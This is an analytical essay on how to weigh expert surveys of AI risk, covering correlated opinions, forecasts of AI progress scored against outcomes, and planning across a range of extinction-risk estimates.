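When several experts agree, the strength of the evidence depends on how they came to agree. Suppose experts endorse a claim 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. One endorsement then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 1.5. If ten experts endorse it independently, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If one persuasive speaker convinced all ten, and they would have agreed with the speaker whatever the truth was, the odds rise only by a factor of 1.5, because only the speaker's opinion is evidence.

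A claim that starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, would reach about 75% in the independent case and about 7% in the other. Real groups fall in between. Experts who hear an argument also check it, and their failure to find a flaw is some evidence for it. If the ten had learned from three separate sources and added nothing of their own, the factor would be 1.5³, or about 3.4, which would raise 5% to about 15%.

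A similar calculation applies to averages of numerical forecasts. If n people's errors all have a correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people whose errors are independent. With 2,778 respondents and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten people. The correlation here is only an example, since nobody can measure it for forecasts about 2100. The large sample is still worth having, because it shows precisely what AI researchers think. It gives much less help with whether they are right.

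Interviewers are unlikely to be the main source of shared opinion. If all 42 of Gates's interviewees who reported a lasting effect had answered the 2023 ESPAI, and each had raised their estimated probability of extinction by 10 percentage points, the survey's mean would have risen by about 0.15 points. Books, films, open letters and famous colleagues reach far more people. Ten sceptical researchers who all repeat one well-known critic's objection also provide little more than one opinion. A survey could estimate the size of the problem by asking people where they first met the argument that most influenced them, then counting how many name the same few sources.

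### Scoring forecasts against events

Some expert forecasts can now be checked, and many of those about AI progress were too slow. The ESPAI asked when AI could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, for instance one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In 2023, the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050.

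It took less than three years. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The dispute affects how strictly the event fits the words "without more input from humans", but either way AI can do such mathematics decades before the date the survey forecast.

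A single surprise doesn't show that a probability was wrong. If the chance had been the same every year, an even chance within 27 years would mean about a 7% chance within three. But other forecasts missed in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT's participants underestimated AI on several tests, the superforecasters most of all. GPT-5.2 reached LEAP's 2030 forecast for hard programming problems years early. That result is less dramatic than it sounds because the set contained only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out.

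The AI Digest survey did better, although its 421 forecasters, mostly recruited on social media and through a newsletter, were far from representative. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
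|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

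A self-selected sample doesn't reliably show what a profession thinks, but it may still forecast well. These forecasters came close on most of the tests of AI ability, but they predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a good record on next year's test scores does not show whose view of the next 25 years is right. The results are a reason to plan for earlier dates than the ESPAI gives for intellectual work, but not to raise or lower its estimates of extinction risk, which depend on questions that test scores have not resolved.

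### Planning with a range

For a strategist, the 2023 ESPAI is useful as a range of estimates, each paired with the wording of its question. Depending on the question, the mean probability of an outcome as bad as extinction ran from 9% to 19%, and the median was 5% or 10%. The true uncertainty is wider, because every version asked for a percentage, and nobody has tested how much lower experts' answers would be in another format.

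Many decisions are the same anywhere in that range. Suppose a $1 billion research programme would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. If a planner values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the programme is worth its cost whenever the chance of extinction is above 1 in 80,000. The ESPAI's medians are well above that threshold, and so are the superforecasters' 0.38% and the sceptics' 0.12% in the adversarial collaboration. Only the public's 1 in 30 million is below it, with an expected benefit of under $3 million. The planner should worry less about whether the risk is 5% or 10% and more about whether the programme would really remove a hundredth of it.

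In 2023, 70% of the researchers who responded to ESPAI thought society should give AI safety research higher priority, and answers to the two versions of the question were also similar.

Other decisions have a threshold inside the range. A government willing to halt AI development for ten years only if the risk were above 7% would carry on if it used the median for "future AI advances" and stop if it used the one for "human inability to control" AI. The survey can't settle which to use, so ministers who cite one of them are choosing a policy by choosing a wording. They would do better to argue about the threshold and how much a halt would reduce the risk.

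The same applies to dates. A regulator that needs ten years to hire inspectors and write standards should start now under either wording, because the 10% dates are 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations. For a pension system that depends on whether people will still have jobs in 2070, the 50% dates, 2047 and 2116, lead to opposite conclusions. Its managers can avoid choosing between them by writing rules that take effect when something observable happens, such as wages falling below a set share of national income.
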